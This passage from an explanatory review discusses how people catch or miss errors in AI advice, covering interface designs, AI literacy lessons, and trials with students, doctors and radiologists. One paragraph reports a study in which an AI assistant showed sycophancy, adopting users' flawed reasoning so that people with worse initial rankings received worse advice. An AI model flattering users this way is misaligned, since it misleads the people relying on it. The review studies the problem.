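The last pattern suggests that making users pause may not be enough. Those users had doubts, but they tried to resolve them by asking the same model that had made the mistake.

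These signs are far from a working detector. Each appeared in only one or two of the tasks, and some came from small samples, including one of nine cases of hesitation. The experiment measured only how people handled planted errors, so it can't show whether the users who seemed careful would also have rejected more right answers. Copying a good answer quickly is sensible, so a program that treats all copying as a fault would interrupt many people unnecessarily.

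### Must a better design be slower and less pleasant?

The main objection to designs that encourage checking is that people won't use them. A company whose chatbot makes customers wait 30 seconds may lose them to a competitor that doesn't. The complexity ratings in the meal experiment give this objection some support, as does other research in which people disliked getting AI advice after they had already decided.

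Showing sources is the best counterexample. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and people rated the answers more highly. They spent only about 11 seconds longer on a question when the answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong, which means much of the extra time went to answers that needed checking. Predicted contrastive explanations also avoided the lower ratings that came with answering first, although the evidence for them is more about learning than catching errors.

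Forcing is harder to defend as a default, but designers could reserve it for doubtful cases, as Buçinca and colleagues proposed. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a signal flags 20 answers, including 6 of the wrong ones. The table uses rough estimates from the meal experiment, in which forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right.

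| When people have to wait 30 seconds | Total delay | Extra errors caught | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 50 minutes | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Only the 20 flagged answers | 10 minutes | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Delaying every answer loses more right answers than it saves, while delaying only the flagged ones gives a small net gain. That gain depends on the invented signal picking out wrong answers much better than chance. A signal based on the model's own confidence would miss many stable errors. Software might do better by looking for facts that make a case unusual, such as a site near a river or a contract that redefines a common word. It could then show the user the flood map or the definition instead of a countdown.

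## Does teaching people about AI help them catch its errors?

Designers can show people the flood map only in their own product, but someone who has learned to catch AI errors could do it with any chatbot. This is one reason educators want schools to teach *AI literacy*, the knowledge and skills needed to use AI well.

Some lessons explain how language models work, and others have people practise on poor answers. Ordinary professional training teaches the subject of the answers. Any of these could raise people's quiz scores without changing which answers they accept. A lesson could also make people reject more advice, both right and wrong, without raising *D*, the gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

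### Lessons on how models work

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that lets non-experts look inside a language model. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the site shows which tokens each layer's internal state is closest to. Users can also copy an internal state from one prompt into another. In the main example, the model completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome", but completes it with "Paris" after the user copies in a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

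The researchers randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to use either PatchLens (32 people) or Transformer Explainer (29), an existing site about the parts of a model. Afterwards, everyone took a 13-question multiple-choice test. One question was about a model that writes that it is "99% sure" the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The right answer is that the model generates the "99%" in the same way as the rest of the sentence. Another was about why a chatbot without web search might cite a court case that doesn't exist.

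PatchLens users got 7.4 questions right on average and Transformer Explainer users got 8.7, a difference that could be due to chance. PatchLens users found their tool less mentally demanding and experimented more, with 21 of the 32 writing a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. But PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher despite scoring lower, and one of their weakest topics was the difference between a confident answer and a correct one. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate people overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

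Participants in the PatchLens study didn't have to accept or reject any advice, so the study can't show whether either site helps people catch errors. It also had no group without a tool, and it tested people immediately after the session.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, measured how often students accepted ChatGPT's answers. They gave 36 Estonian students in their final year of school either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text. The longer text also explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, showed examples of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. It took about three and a half minutes longer to read. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles while looking at ChatGPT's solutions. Half of the solutions were wrong.

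| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Longer text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |

The longer text seems to have made students trust ChatGPT less without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. The drop in acceptance of right advice was statistically reliable, but the drop for wrong advice was not. With so few students, the true change in acceptance of wrong advice could plausibly be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. If the averages are accurate, ChatGPT would have to be wrong more than about 71% of the time for the text to improve students' decisions.

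Rejecting wrong advice didn't help much either. Students who did so picked the right answer from the other four 32% of the time, little better than guessing. In one puzzle, ChatGPT calculated an object's weight as −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its answer.

A likely reason for the poor result is that knowing how a model predicts text gives people grounds to doubt every answer but doesn't help them identify the wrong ones. A student had to read the solution to catch the −200 grams.

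Role-playing a model's training had a similarly limited effect on trust. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who did this reported higher AI literacy than a control group of 133 (55.2 points versus 51.4). Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because the control group's material also discussed AI's limitations.

### Warnings and practice

Some earlier lessons worked better, including two that Puppart and Aru cite. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, a short warning that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In a 2023 trial by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin's warning told people when to expect errors, which may be more useful than telling them that errors happen. But Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not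 trust in the same way as a chatbot.

Practice seems more promising, though the evidence is limited. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French school with pupils aged about 13 to 15. The pupils learned how models work and fail, discussed common problems in models' answers, and practised improving prompts. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out important information and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

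| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop pupils accepted fewer incomplete prompts. The small difference for complete prompts could be chance. The pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. This looks more like a better ability to tell good from bad than general distrust, although the study found no reliable improvement in how well the pupils told complete prompts from incomplete ones.

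Pupils who hadn't taken the workshop scored about 4 points lower on problems where they replaced a complete prompt than on those where they kept it. Pupils who had taken it showed no such drop, perhaps because they knew better what a prompt needed to include.

School timetables determined which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The pupils' own ratings of their knowledge and attitudes didn't predict how well they did, which is a good reason to measure behaviour as well. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, so it may not help them catch a complete, plausible answer that is false.

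Teaching people about AI can also improve the advice it gives them. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, then consulted an AI assistant before making a final ranking. People with worse initial rankings got worse advice, because the assistant tended to adopt their reasoning. Teaching people about this tendency, called *sycophancy*, made the assistant copy fewer of their wrong rankings, but some errors still carried through.

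Lincroft and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Vu and others in which *inoculation* led students to check ChatGPT's output more often. Inoculation usually means warning people about a problem in advance or showing them mild examples of it.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

A longer course doesn't necessarily protect people from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got recommendations without errors, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three cases.

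| | No planted errors (22 doctors) | Errors in three cases (22 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 and 18 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, first-choice accuracy on those cases fell by about 29 points, based on the unadjusted figures. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

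The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but not whether the course helped. Every doctor completed the training before taking part, as specified in the trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025). Untrained doctors might have followed even more of the errors. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice made doctors do worse than they would have done alone.

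### Knowing the subject

Experience in the subject itself seems to help people reject wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

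| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Lowest possible *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −0.5 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 6.1 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 27.8 |

In the last column, every incorrect rating after a wrong suggestion counts as accepting that suggestion. Some radiologists may have chosen a different wrong rating, which would make *D* higher.

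When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms, but they were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. Experience takes years to gain, and the researchers couldn't assign it at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

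In a smaller simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* similarly found that more senior trainees were much less likely to be misled, with an odds ratio of 0.09. At that ratio, if a junior trainee were misled 80% of the time, a senior one would be misled about 26% of the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

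Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that in about 75% of studies on the topic, people distrusted algorithms and overrode them, even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate. The effect is reportedly strongest among highly trained experts. The experienced radiologists didn't show this tendency, but they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

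### Does using AI teach people to manage without it?

People might also learn to judge information just by working with a good AI system. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested this at MIT with 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, and then judged new items alone.

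The chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, so people had become worse at telling fake items from real ones, not just more suspicious.

In the paper, the 15-point decline is between the tests that followed the chatbot conversations in weeks 0 and 4. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes it as a decline from people's performance before the study. On the tests before the conversations, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. The smaller drop suggests that people partly recovered between sessions. The researchers didn't test anyone after week 4, so they can't say how long any loss lasts.

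They also had no group that did the same tests without AI, so tiredness or boredom may explain some of the decline, especially at the end of a 40-minute session. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using AI, which makes a real loss of skill more plausible.

People were poor judges of their own progress. Eighteen of the 67 (27%) started out sceptical but came to feel that the AI was teaching them. One said in week 0 that it had taught them nothing, but in week 4 that it had taught them to compare sources. The paper reports the decline only for the whole group, so some of these 18 may have improved.

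The study gave people no practice at catching the chatbot's errors. Beforehand, the researchers had removed the six news items that the chatbot got wrong, and it then tried to persuade people of the right answer on the rest. People who use an accurate chatbot like this mostly practise agreeing with it. Chatbots do make mistakes in ordinary use, but people can't learn from the ones they never discover.

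How the chatbot talks to people may matter too. Danry told MIT News that AI systems that give direct answers are more likely to encourage reliance than those that ask questions. In the study, people who were asked more guiding questions tended to do worse on fake items during the conversation and better on new ones afterwards. But guiding questions were even more strongly linked to accuracy before the conversations. The researchers interpret this as learning across sessions, but the chatbot may simply have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers, then test both groups without AI.
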